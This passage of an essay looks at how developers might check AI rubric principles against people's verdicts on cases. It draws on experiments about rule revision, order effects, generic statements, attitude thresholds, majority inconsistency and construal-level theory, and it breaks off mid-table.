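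About two thirds of the participants never returned, although their first ratings were similar to those of the participants who did. The experiments also compared groups, so they don't show how many individuals changed their minds, and a lower rating is not a rejection. Perhaps more importantly, Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have been thinking of killing an innocent person when they agreed to "whatever means necessary". The case may have shown them what the words covered without changing any belief. Reflective equilibrium allows for both effects, since clarifying a principle is one way of revising it. But the experiments didn't let participants keep the principle and change the verdict, so they can't show whether people would rather give up the principle or the verdict.

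### When people break rules they have accepted

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people revise either the rules they endorsed or the choices they made between gambles for small sums of money. They asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted their choices to follow six rules that economists regard as basic to rational choice. One rule says that someone who picks a gamble from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed.

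If a participant accepted a rule, the experimenters might later use it to choose a gamble for them and pay out any winnings. To find out whether people would accept anything that looked like a rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each one. Under the reverse of the rule above, someone who picks a gamble from three must switch to the other remaining gamble when one of the two they rejected is removed. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed rules about 10 per cent of the time.

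Participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to make people break the rules. In one set of three, black offered a 20 per cent chance of $10, grey a 40 per cent chance of $6, and white a 20 per cent chance of $7. White is worse than black, so removing it shouldn't change the choice between black and grey, but a participant might choose black from the three and grey from the remaining two. Accepting a rule didn't make people better at following it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance.

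Finally, participants saw each accepted rule next to the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or change neither.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

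When people made their answers consistent, they sided with a standard rule 79 per cent of the time and with a reversed rule 36 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. But people also changed their choices to obey a reversed rule in a fifth of conflicts, even though hardly anyone finds such a rule sensible. Some of the 47 per cent therefore probably reflects the same willingness to go along with whatever rule they are shown.

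The result also varies a good deal from rule to rule. In an online version with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the independence rule, under which someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after the experimenter mixes both with the same third gamble. When choices conflicted with the rule, participants changed them to fit it 31 per cent of the time, and they changed choices to fit its reverse at the same rate. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the original laboratory data one rule at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026). They found that people sided with the standard rule more than with its reverse for only two of the six. These were the rule about removing an option and transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

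Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using the rule about removing an option. Participants who had accepted the rule but broken it changed an average of 21 per cent of the offending choices to fit it, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The difference is reliable, but participants left most violations unchanged. Of all participants, 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its reverse, so at least 29 per cent accepted both. Including a few reversed principles in a consultation would show how much of the agreement comes from people who also accept the reverse.

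Bayle and colleagues suspect that people fail to correct violations of the more complicated rules because they can't recognise them, even with the rule and the choices side by side. If so, the fourth step of the procedure will work only when participants understand why a principle favours one answer over another.

### From gambles to moral cases

The transplant case made people less sure of a principle, whereas the gambles mostly made them change their choices. This may be because people revise whichever judgment they are less confident in. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all. A choice between two gambles that seem about equally good is easy to give up, but hardly anyone doubts that killing a patient for his organs is wrong. If people generally revise the less certain judgment, they already do roughly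 what Rawls's method recommends. But neither study measured how confident people were in the principle or in their judgments about the cases, so this explanation is only a conjecture.

There are other reasons not to apply the 47 per cent to moral principles. A participant who breaks a rule about gambles affects nobody else's money. The rules are also purely formal, and it is hard to think of a sensible exception to transitivity. But someone who learns that she has gone against "respect the user's autonomy" can reply that she never meant the principle to cover heart attacks. Struchiner and colleagues also showed people legal problems in both abstract and concrete form, and found no single pattern of revision that held across their samples.

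Careful thought does not always favour the rule either. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test of whether people check an intuitive answer before accepting it. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the rule in 30 per cent. This is weak evidence against the idea that verdicts come from impulse and principles from reflection, at least for the one rule in the online study.

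The experiment's design carries over to moral questions better than its percentages do. A developer can ask for principles, collect verdicts, show people where their own judgments conflict and offer every option in neutral terms. The developer would be wise not to show too many conflicts at once. In the laboratory, people left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40 per cent at the last. That rise may be due to chance, but a much larger one in another version of the experiment suggests that people got tired. Someone who leaves a conflict unresolved may therefore want to keep both judgments, or may just be tired.

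### Revising as a group

Rawls and Daniels described how one person could work out her own views, but a rubric has to serve many people, who may start from different judgments and reach different equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to make the method public. People can each reach their own equilibrium and see whether their principles converge, perhaps for different reasons. Researchers can take both verdicts and theories from the public, as Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did when they revised their account of social disadvantage in response to interviews. Or researchers can take only the public's verdicts on cases and adjust the principles themselves. This last option suits people who have no worked-out principles, but they never have to reconsider their verdicts, so only the principles change. The same is true when a developer rewrites a rubric after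 studying preference data.

In WeBuildAI, a 2019 project on distributing donated food, each participant compared a model built from rules they had stated with one learned from their choices between cases. The comparison gave participants a say in which of their judgments should represent them. But picking one model still means choosing between principles and verdicts, and someone who thinks each model is right about different cases would need a way to combine them.

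*PolicyCraft* comes closer to revising principles and verdicts together. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a website where members of a community propose rules and discuss concrete cases. Members vote on whether each case should be allowed, regardless of the current rules, and then propose or reword rules to match. Comparing the votes on cases with the votes on rules helps to locate a disagreement. If people agree about the cases but not about a rule, the rule's wording is probably at fault, but if they disagree about the cases, no rewording will satisfy everyone.

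Students in two university courses used PolicyCraft to write rules on when they could use generative AI in their coursework. Other students used a version that let them write rules together but gave them no structured help with cases. Kuo and colleagues report that the PolicyCraft rules had stronger support and more consensus among the students who wrote them. PolicyCraft users also found it easier to understand one another's views and were more eager to revise rules in response to other people's cases. The instructors and students then refined the rules, and the courses adopted them.

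Because both groups wrote their own rules, pride of authorship can't easily explain the difference, which is good evidence that working through cases helps a small group agree on principles. But support for a finished rule is still endorsement, so judging whether the rules were a good standard for a rubric would also require testing how well they settle cases the students had never discussed. Students on the same course also have much more in common than the users of a chatbot, so the same process might leave a national sample with many more disagreements about cases.

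### When the order of cases decides the principle

Reflective equilibrium requires people's final principles to depend on the content of the cases they considered. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, then asked them about general principles. They found that the philosophers' principles also depended on the order of the cases.

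One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Many philosophers use it to justify throwing the switch but not pushing the stranger in the trolley problem. People who judge the pushing case first tend to condemn it and then rate throwing the switch about equally bad. People who judge the switch case first tend to approve of it, and about half then rate pushing differently. Eric Schwitzgebel's own account of the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), reports how the order of the cases affected endorsement of the doctrine. Some of the philosophers had also judged a second pair of cases, on whether luck affects blame, in an order that influenced them in the same direction.

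| Philosophers who endorsed double effect | Order that favours a distinction | Order that favours equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| By order of the trolley cases | 62% | 46% |
| Both pairs pushing the same way | 70% | 28% |
| Both pairs, only those with a PhD and expertise in ethics | 62% | 29% |

The philosophers had all read the same cases by the time they answered. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 42 in every 100 philosophers would have answered differently had the order of both pairs been reversed. Schwitzgebel concludes that many reached their verdicts partly because of the order, then picked a principle that justified those verdicts.

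In the discussion below Schwitzgebel's post, Jeremy Pierce objected that finding a principle to fit one's verdicts is a proper way of doing ethics, and reflective equilibrium does recommend it. Schwitzgebel replied that this isn't necessarily wrong and may even lead to the truth, but he worried that the verdicts depended on the order of the cases, which the philosophers themselves would have thought irrelevant. The weakness of the method is that it can hide this problem. If order distorts a verdict and people then revise their principle to match, the two will agree, and nobody looking at the result will be able to detect the distortion.

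Other participants' answers about double effect did not vary with the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them never connected the abstract question with the trolley cases they had read much earlier. In the procedure above, organisers make that connection for members of the public by showing them how a principle bears on their verdicts, so their principles may become as sensitive to order as the philosophers' were.

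Randomising the order of the cases, as a defender might propose, stops one arbitrary order from influencing everybody in the same direction, but it doesn't produce a correct answer. If half the philosophers had seen each order of the trolley cases, about 54 per cent would have endorsed the doctrine overall. That small majority would come from averaging a group in which most people endorsed the doctrine and a group in which most did not, and a different mix of orders could have reversed it.

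Randomising is more useful as a test. Organisers can compare the groups and accept a principle only if it has enough support after every order they try. With a threshold of 50 per cent, double effect fails, because its support fell to 46 per cent in one group and 28 per cent in another. A principle that 88 per cent endorse after one order and 85 per cent after another passes easily. Ten cases have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so organisers can try only a sample. They can include the orders most likely to affect support, such as those that put the most shocking case first or last. They can also repeat the questions some weeks later.

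Under wide reflective equilibrium, people can also respond by taking the psychology of order effects into account. The evidence on whether reflection helps is discouraging. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario, but the order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Telling people specifically about order effects might work better. When a reader suggested this, Schwitzgebel said he didn't know what would happen, and that a warning might even make things worse by increasing people's desire to look consistent.

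A result could be stable for a bad reason, such as a prejudice that everyone shares, so passing the test doesn't prove a principle right. Failing it is more informative. Rawls accepted that the course of someone's reflection might affect where she ends up, and that she might have no unique equilibrium. A philosopher can accept that, but a developer can't validate a rubric against a principle that people endorse or reject depending on which case they considered first. The developer should report the support after each order of cases, and leave the rubric item unvalidated until people find a version they endorse in either order.

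## The view that principles and verdicts need not agree

On the fourth view, people often do not need to resolve a conflict between a principle and a verdict, whereas under reflective equilibrium they should revise one or the other. Someone can endorse "respect the user's autonomy", prefer the answer that tells the man with chest pains to call an ambulance, and keep both after careful thought. Philosophers, psychologists and political theorists have described several ways in which general statements and particular judgments can differ without anyone making a mistake. If they are right, a developer who counts every mismatch against a principle will reject principles that people sincerely hold.

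### Duties that compete

W. D. Ross gave the classic account of competing duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way she could help the victims of an accident. Ross thought that she should break the promise to help them, but that the promise still matters, so she should feel some regret and make it up to her friend. He called keeping promises a "prima facie" duty. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto", because "prima facie" suggests a duty that may turn out not to exist.

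A duty of this kind differs from a rule with an exception. The mother in Matricardi's example has no reason to keep her son indoors when a fire breaks out next door. The woman in Ross's example has a reason to keep walking, but the victims' injuries give her a stronger reason to stop.

A developer can look for this difference in people's verdicts. If safety outweighs autonomy for the man with chest pains, autonomy should still affect how people want him to be told to call an ambulance. They should prefer an answer that explains the danger and then deals with his question about sleep to one that orders him to call and refuses to discuss anything else. If the autonomy principle doesn't apply when a life is at risk, it gives them no reason to prefer either answer. To test this, the developer needs to compare two answers that both tell him to call an ambulance, and most comparisons would include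 only one.

Weighted rubrics already treat their items as pro tanto, meaning that other items can outweigh them. If respecting the user's wishes earns 3 points and protecting life earns 8, the ambulance answer beats the answer about sleep by 8 to 3 without an exception in the autonomy item. The invented Rubric A did badly when a life was at risk because nothing else in it outweighed autonomy. Its principle may have been sound, and the rubric may just have had too few items.

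Ross held that the general duties are self-evident, but that a judgment about what to do when they conflict is never more than a probable opinion. He thought no formula could settle how much each duty weighs. Two people can therefore share every principle and still disagree about a case, which makes it harder to infer someone's principles from a verdict.

### Statements that tolerate exceptions

"Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three. Linguists call a statement like this a generic. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that ordinary moral principles often work the same way. Germans who lied to the Nazis about the Jews hiding in their houses did nothing wrong, but "lying is wrong" can still be true, as can "all else being equal, lying is wrong". Their lies refute the universal principle "lying is always wrong". A principle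 that lists its exceptions, such as "lying is always wrong, except to save an innocent life", is also universal, so a single justified lie of another kind would refute it.

People often fail to notice whether a statement is generic or universal. Lerner and Leslie describe experiments in which adults accepted false statements such as "all tigers have stripes" 78 per cent of the time. They accepted statements such as "all lions have manes", which are false of an entire sex, 51 per cent of the time, though most of them knew the facts that made the statements false. In 40 per cent of trials in a later experiment, people accepted a statement of the second kind and then correctly said that only one sex has the feature. When they answered the factual question first, they still made the mistake in 19 per cent of trials. People probably check whether the generic is true, and reject the universal only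 if an exception comes to mind.

A participant who agrees that an AI should always respect autonomy may therefore be agreeing only that an AI should respect autonomy. Organisers could test this by giving each wording to a separate group. If both groups agree at the same rate, organisers shouldn't treat agreement with the "always" wording as a rejection of exceptions. Reminding people of exceptions may not be enough to make them take "always" literally. In the experiment with the factual questions, answering those questions first reduced agreement with statements like the one about lions but increased agreement with statements like the one about tigers from 70 to 90 per cent.

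The same habit could explain part of Prothro and Grigg's result. Lerner and Leslie cite a study in which people were much readier to accept "all lambs are friendly" than "all dirty German lambs are friendly", although the first statement implies the second. Someone who hears "every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" as a generic can accept it and then reject it for citizens who pay no tax. The voters' answers would then be compatible, but excluding those citizens could still be unfair.

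The experiments were mostly about animals and everyday objects, so applying them to morality is an inference. Lerner and Leslie support it with a study in which people judged whether actions were morally good or bad, or good or bad in some other way. Moral judgments were more closely associated than the other judgments with the view that everyone should have to do the action, or that nobody should be allowed to, without exception. This suggests people generalise easily from moral judgments, but it doesn't show that they would take back the universal rule once they thought of exceptions.

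Lerner and Leslie think a universal principle should give way to a conflicting verdict unless other cases support the principle and there is independent reason to distrust the verdict, so they do not conclude that principles and verdicts are equally good guides. Their example is Singer's principle that people should prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. This seems to imply that someone who buys a luxury car should have bought a cheaper one and given the difference to charity. The buyer's feeling that he did nothing wrong counts against the principle, unless there is reason to attribute that feeling to selfishness.

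A later paper, *Moral Principles as Generics*, argues that principles may be fundamental to how people acquire moral knowledge and yet unsuited to deciding whether a particular action is right. It also allows that some principles regularly admit exceptions while others arguably have none. If that is correct, "respect the user's autonomy" and "never help anyone torture a child" need different tests, because one firmly held contrary verdict would be a serious problem for the ban on helping torturers but not for the principle of autonomy.

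### Low and high thresholds

Saying that one favours something is usually easier than acting on it. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell used this to explain why people's attitudes and actions seem inconsistent. One of his examples came from Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States in the early 1930s with a Chinese couple. Of about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one turned them away. But when LaPiere later sent a questionnaire, more than 90 per cent of the businesses that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Campbell pointed out that refusing a polite couple at the desk is more awkward than refusing on paper. A mildly prejudiced owner might therefore refuse them on paper but give them a room. He would be inconsistent only if he welcomed them on paper and turned them away at the desk.

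Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, compare the idea to a mathematics test with questions of increasing difficulty. A student who can integrate can also add, but failing at integration doesn't show that a student can't add. Four invented participants might respond to items about autonomy like this, with the easiest item at the top:

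| | Ruth | Omar | Kate | Lars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that an AI should respect users' autonomy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wants it to help a user resign from a secure job without arguing | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wants it to give a climber a packing list for a dangerous solo ascent | no | no | yes | yes |
| Wants it to give a man with chest pains only the sleep advice he asked for | no | no | no | no |

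All four endorse the principle but depart from it in at least one case. Ruth, Omar and Kate still answer consistently, because each supports autonomy only up to some level of difficulty. They differ in how much autonomy matters to them. Lars's answers don't fit the order, since he supports autonomy for the climber but not for the employee. He may have a reason, such as sympathy for climbers, but the strength of his commitment to autonomy can't explain his answers.

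Real answers are never this tidy, so Kaiser and Wilson replace Campbell's strict ladder with the Rasch model, which gives only the probability that somebody passes an item:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − strength of attitude))

Suppose everyone's attitude to autonomy has a strength of 1. Then 95 per cent of people support an item with a difficulty of −2, such as agreeing with the principle, and 12 per cent support an item with a difficulty of 3, such as the case of the chest pains. The gap is 83 percentage points even though everyone has the same attitude.

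Campbell's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to verdicts on AI answers. Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, describe behavioral costs as time, money and effort, but ticking one answer rather than another takes almost none of these. In the table, difficulty instead means how strongly other considerations count against autonomy in each case. Kaiser and Wilson also require researchers to check that the items have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. That may not hold for values, since a devout participant and a secular one could easily disagree about whether helping with an abortion or with a divorce is the harder case.

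The argument also explains a gap between principles and verdicts without justifying it. Some of Prothro and Grigg's voters endorsed minority rights but would not have let a Black citizen run for mayor. Campbell's model could describe their commitment to equality as too weak to overcome their racial prejudice. That would make their answers predictable, but prejudice should not outweigh equality. A defender of the fourth view has to ask what outweighed the principle and whether people would accept it as a good reason.

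### Comparing like with like

A principle covers many situations, whereas a verdict covers only one. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* that many disappointing results in psychology came from comparing attitudes and actions that differed in breadth like this. They described both by their target, action, context and time. After reviewing the research, they concluded that attitudes are strongly related to behaviour only when the two match in at least target and action.

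The principle "Respect the user's autonomy" specifies very little beyond whom it applies to. A verdict on the man with chest pains concerns a particular answer to a particular man who can't sleep and may be having a heart attack. A researcher can make the principle more specific by asking whether a chatbot should give only sleep advice to users with chest pains. The answers would probably predict the verdict well, but only because the question nearly repeats the case. The alternative is to leave the principle general and compare it with verdicts on many cases.

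Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, did this with behaviour. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, then gave them opportunities to take part in environmental activities over the next eight months. People's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.29 with whether they took any one opportunity, and a correlation of 0.62 with a single index combining the activities. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences in behaviour that attitudes account for statistically, which is about 8 per cent for a single opportunity and about 38 per cent for the index.

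With only 44 people, the data are compatible with a second correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. But the improvement makes sense, because whether someone turns up on a given Saturday depends on the weather, their health and their other plans. These influences differ between activities and partly cancel out in the total, just as averaging several verdicts makes them more reliable. A developer who checks whether people who value autonomy chose the autonomous answer in one case has the same problem as a researcher who records attendance on a single Saturday.

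Averaging does not cancel an influence that affects every case in the same direction. If all 40 cases in a test involve medical emergencies, people who value autonomy will repeatedly decide against it and will look indifferent to it in the overall results. The test needs many cases, with different considerations competing with the principle across them.

### A majority that contradicts itself

A group can also hold inconsistent views when none of its members do. Suppose three people consider whether an AI should answer a climber's questions about a dangerous solo route. One premise is that an AI should answer questions about risks that fall only on the adult who asks, and the other is that the risks of this climb fall only on the climber. Together they imply that the AI should answer.

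| | An AI should answer when only the adult who asks is at risk | Only the climber is at risk | The AI should answer the climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | yes | yes | yes |
| Peter | yes | no | no |
| Mina | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Joan accepts both premises and the conclusion. Peter accepts the general principle but thinks the climber might endanger a rescue team. Mina agrees that only the climber is at risk, but doesn't think an AI should help people endanger themselves. All three reason correctly, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion.

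Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments on propositions connected like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives everyone equal influence, and decides every proposition by the same rule from people's opinions on that proposition alone.

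If a developer turns the popular premises into a rubric, the AI will therefore answer the climber, although two of the three people think it shouldn't. If the developer follows the verdicts instead, the AI will refuse, but the developer won't be able to give a reason that most of the group accepts. Neither Peter nor Mina has made a mistake, so asking them to correct one would be pointless.

The same possibility affects the arithmetic for finding inconsistent individuals. The calculation in the invented example assumed that everyone agreed about what autonomy required in each case. If people might disagree about that, the smallest possible share who contradict themselves is

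share who endorse the principle + share who think it requires the answer + share who reject the answer − 200%

In the invented example, 88 per cent endorsed unqualified autonomy and at least 51 per cent rejected the answer it favoured. If everyone thought autonomy required that answer, at least 39 per cent were inconsistent. If only 70 per cent thought so, the minimum falls to 9 per cent, and at 61 per cent it reaches zero. Researchers can find the actual share by also asking each participant which answer the principle favours, then comparing that response with the same person's views on the principle and the case.

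This reasoning does less to excuse Prothro and Grigg's voters. The minimum could be zero on the taxpayer referendums only if nearly 45 per cent of them denied that barring people from a vote reduces their influence, or that people who pay no tax are citizens, and few voters can have denied either.

### Looking for a shift in verdicts

A pro tanto principle predicts that, other things being equal, people will be more willing to choose an answer the more it respects the principle. It doesn't predict which answer they will choose in each case. A developer can test the prediction by writing two versions of each case that differ only in whether, or how strongly, the principle applies.

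For autonomy, the versions could differ in whether the user says what kind of help he wants. In one, the man mentions his chest pains and asks how to get to sleep. In the other, he adds that he wants an answer to that question and nothing else. Different participants see each version, and everyone chooses between an answer that does only what the user asked and one that tries to change his mind. The results might look like this:

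| Participants who prefer the answer that does only what the user asked | No wish stated | Wish stated | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with chest pains | 4% | 9% | +5 |
| Climber planning a solo ascent | 52% | 70% | +18 |
| Employee leaving a secure job | 61% | 86% | +25 |

These invented figures show how the shift test differs from pairwise accuracy. Even when the man states his wish, 91 per cent want the chatbot to go beyond it, so the case counts against a rubric item on autonomy under pairwise accuracy. Under the shift test it counts slightly in favour, because stating the wish made a few more people willing to respect it.

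Keeping other things equal is difficult. A user who says he wants nothing else may also seem better informed, and participants may then think he needs less advice. The developer could add a third version with an equally long sentence unrelated to the user's wishes, or state in every version that the user knows the risks.

The test also needs many cases, partly because the result from a single case is too noisy. With 50 people judging each version, the margin of error on the shift in one case is about 20 percentage points, so a shift of 5 points could easily be chance. With 40 cases, the margin on the average shift is about 3 points if the judgments are independent, and somewhat more if the same people judge several cases. Chen and colleagues' data, which pair stated priorities with ratings of AI answers, allow a related test.

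### Stating in advance what would count against a principle

A critic of this view will say that nothing could refute a pro tanto principle. If people follow it, the developer counts that as support, and if they don't, the developer says something outweighed it. Someone could defend an arbitrary principle, such as "an AI should mention the weather", in the same way.

Lerner and Leslie discuss a similar worry about generics, and distinguish exceptions from counterexamples. People still accept "ravens are black" despite white albino ravens. But they gave up "swans are white" after finding large numbers of black swans in Australia, because the best explanation was that the black swans were a different species, so being white is not part of what it is to be a swan. Scattered departures from "respect the user's autonomy", each with its own explanation, are like the albino ravens. If people ignored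 the user's wishes in every question about health, however minor, that would be more like the black swans, and the principle would need to be narrowed or replaced.

A developer can make that distinction testable by committing to criteria before anyone collects verdicts. For example, the developer might keep autonomy in the rubric if the average shift over 40 cases is at least 5 points, with its whole margin of error above zero, and if the shift isn't negative for health, money, dangerous sports or family life taken separately. Otherwise, the developer would narrow or remove the item. The developer should also write down which considerations may outweigh autonomy and which cases involve them. If people set the user's wishes aside in a case where none of those considerations applies, the developer can't invent a new one to explain the result. The principle "An AI should mention the weather"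 would fail this test, because mentioning the weather wouldn't make people prefer an answer about tax.

Checking each kind of case separately also addresses an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who argues that a consideration can count in favour of one action and against another. Pleasure usually counts in an action's favour, but not when it comes from another person's pain. If stating a wish made people less willing to respect it in some kinds of case, a positive average would hide this, and a rubric item with one fixed weight would be wrong for those cases.

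Campbell worried about a similar circularity in his own theory. If researchers infer an attitude from what people do, they can't use it to explain those actions. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this by measuring the attitude with one set of responses and using it to predict another. They used 44 survey reactions to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, the candidates in the 1984 American presidential election, to predict how respondents later said they had voted. Predictions based on people's attitudes to the two candidates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The result shows that such a model can make predictions that might have failed. It provides less evidence about the effect of difficulty, because the researchers had not ranked the reactions by difficulty beforehand, and voting for a candidate one likes is easy.

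A developer can follow the same rule by having one group of participants rate how strong the competing considerations are in each case and another group give the verdicts. If autonomy is pro tanto, the verdicts should support it less as the ratings rise. If support is unrelated to the ratings, there is no evidence that other considerations outweighed autonomy.

Passing these tests shows that an item belongs in the rubric, but not how many points it should carry. A rubric that gives autonomy a weight of 1 and another that gives it a weight of 10 would both predict a shift in the right direction, and only verdicts on cases where autonomy conflicts with something else can help to choose between them. A shift also doesn't show that people approve of what caused it. Findeis and colleagues found that annotators tended to choose overly long answers, so length might easily pass such a test, though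 hardly anyone would vote for it. The fourth view therefore still needs endorsement to exclude influences on people's verdicts that they would disown.

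## Whether abstract wording itself changes moral judgment

The wording of a moral question may influence people without their realising it, just as length may influence annotators who choose long answers. People may judge differently when they think about "users" in general than when they read about one frightened man. If psychologists knew the direction and size of this effect, a developer could correct for it. Suppose 58 per cent of participants want a chatbot to talk a climber called Anna out of a dangerous ascent, and that naming a person always raises support by ten points. Without the name, support would be 48 per cent, which is a minority.

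Psychologists have offered two main explanations, which support opposite corrections. According to construal-level theory, people who think abstractly rely on general values and overlook circumstances, which would be a reason to discount the principles they endorse. The other explanation is that describing an individual arouses feelings that a general question does not, which might be a reason to discount people's verdicts on cases instead.

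### Construal-level theory

A person's construal level is how abstractly or concretely she thinks about something. Construal level theory says this depends on psychological distance, which is how far the thing seems from her own situation here and now. It may be distant in time or space, involve people unlike her, or be unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel.

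Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope applied the theory to morality in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (2008). Their argument has four steps:

1. An act seems distant, for example because it will happen next year and not tomorrow.
2. People therefore think about it more abstractly.
3. Moral principles are general and circumstances are particular, so abstract thinking gives more weight to the principles and less to the circumstances.
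4. Mitigating circumstances then do less to soften people's judgments, so wrong acts seem worse. Good acts seem better, because people pay less attention to facts that make them less admirable.

If this is right, it matters for public consultations, which usually ask about unknown users at no particular time. Participants might endorse "respect the user's autonomy" without qualification because they are not picturing anyone in particular, and might notice the importance of chest pains only when they picture a specific man who has them tonight.

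Eyal and her colleagues gave Israeli participants short stories in which somebody breaks a common moral rule without obviously harming anyone. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her house with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) summarise the results in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. The 58 participants in one experiment judged such acts more harshly if they imagined them happening next year instead of tomorrow. In another, 40 people judged them more harshly from someone else's point of view than from their own. In a third, 47 people gave more credit for good deeds a year away, such as a fashion company's gift to the poor that also raised its sales. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* reports that, for distant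 acts, people also tended to choose the description "desecrating a national symbol" over one of someone cutting a flag into rags.

### When concrete thinking makes people harsher

These experiments changed the distance, on the assumption that abstract thinking would follow. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to change the thinking directly by having 34 students at Northwestern University write about improving their health. Half wrote why they would do it, then why that reason mattered, and so on, which produces increasingly abstract answers. The others wrote how they would do it, in increasingly concrete steps. Everyone then rated the same four stories, including those about the flag and the dog, on a scale where 5 was the harshest. The "why" group averaged 2.5 and the "how" group 3.7, although the theory predicts harsher ratings from the "why" group.

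Gong and Medin found the same pattern in three more experiments, each with between 32 and 46 students. After thinking concretely, students judged a girl who left a dangerously drunk friend at a party more harshly, and they also gave more credit for good deeds. When Gong and Medin repeated the Israeli experiment about time with 36 Northwestern students, those who imagined the acts happening tomorrow judged them more harshly. They suggest that concrete thoughts are easier to picture and that picturing an act strengthens people's reactions to it.

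Žeželj and Jokić tried to settle the disagreement by repeating three of the Israeli experiments and one of Gong and Medin's at Belgrade University. They then combined their data with the other laboratories' results. The effects in this table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary:

| Difference between the groups | Belgrade | All laboratories combined |
|---|---|---|
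| Bad acts happen next year, not tomorrow | No clear effect (116 people) | No clear effect (210) |
| Participants take another person's viewpoint on bad acts, not their own | Harsher by 0.62 (105) | Harsher by 0.62 (145) |
| Good acts happen next year, not tomorrow | No clear effect (84) | No clear effect (131) |
| Participants answer "why" questions before judging bad acts, not "how" questions | Milder by 0.68 (48) | Milder by 0.34 (163) |

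Only the result for another person's viewpoint fits the theory, and it has a simpler explanation. People may think others are more conventional than they are, and so expect someone else to care more about the flag.

The result for "why" questions contradicts the theory, and in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, Gong and Medin call it fairly robust because three research groups in three countries had found it. Eyal, Liberman and Trope replied that "why" questions may not produce abstract thinking about morality. Someone who asks why a family ate its dog may think of the family's reasons rather than the rule it broke. In a study of 83 students, Eyal and colleagues asked some to consider why the people in the stories had acted as they did, asked others to consider how, and gave the rest no such instruction. The "why" group reported thinking more about the circumstances and less about the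 moral value than the "how" group did. The "why" group also judged the acts less harshly, though that difference could be due to chance.

This explanation is plausible, but Eyal and her colleagues proposed it only after the results had contradicted their prediction. It also makes the theory harder to use, because nobody can predict whether an abstract question will make people stricter without knowing what it brings to mind. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* sets out an evolutionary argument that people can be expected to condemn nearby wrongs more than distant ones, partly because condemning a wrong deters others from harming the person who condemns it and those close to that person. A developer who found that people judged nearby cases more harshly could therefore explain it by vividness or by self-protection, and the result alone would not favour either.

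### A large test of distance and abstraction

Calderon and colleagues tested the second step of the argument, that distance makes people think abstractly. They submitted their plan for review, then collected data from 11,775 participants through 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Each participant completed either the close or the distant version of one of four experiments.

Participants chose between two descriptions of each everyday activity. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". Each person's score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose. In this table, a positive effect means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts. Calderon and colleagues repeated published experiments on distance in time and place. They found no suitable originals for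 the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same designs.

| Distance | Close and distant versions | Effect | Original effect | Effect allowing for positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
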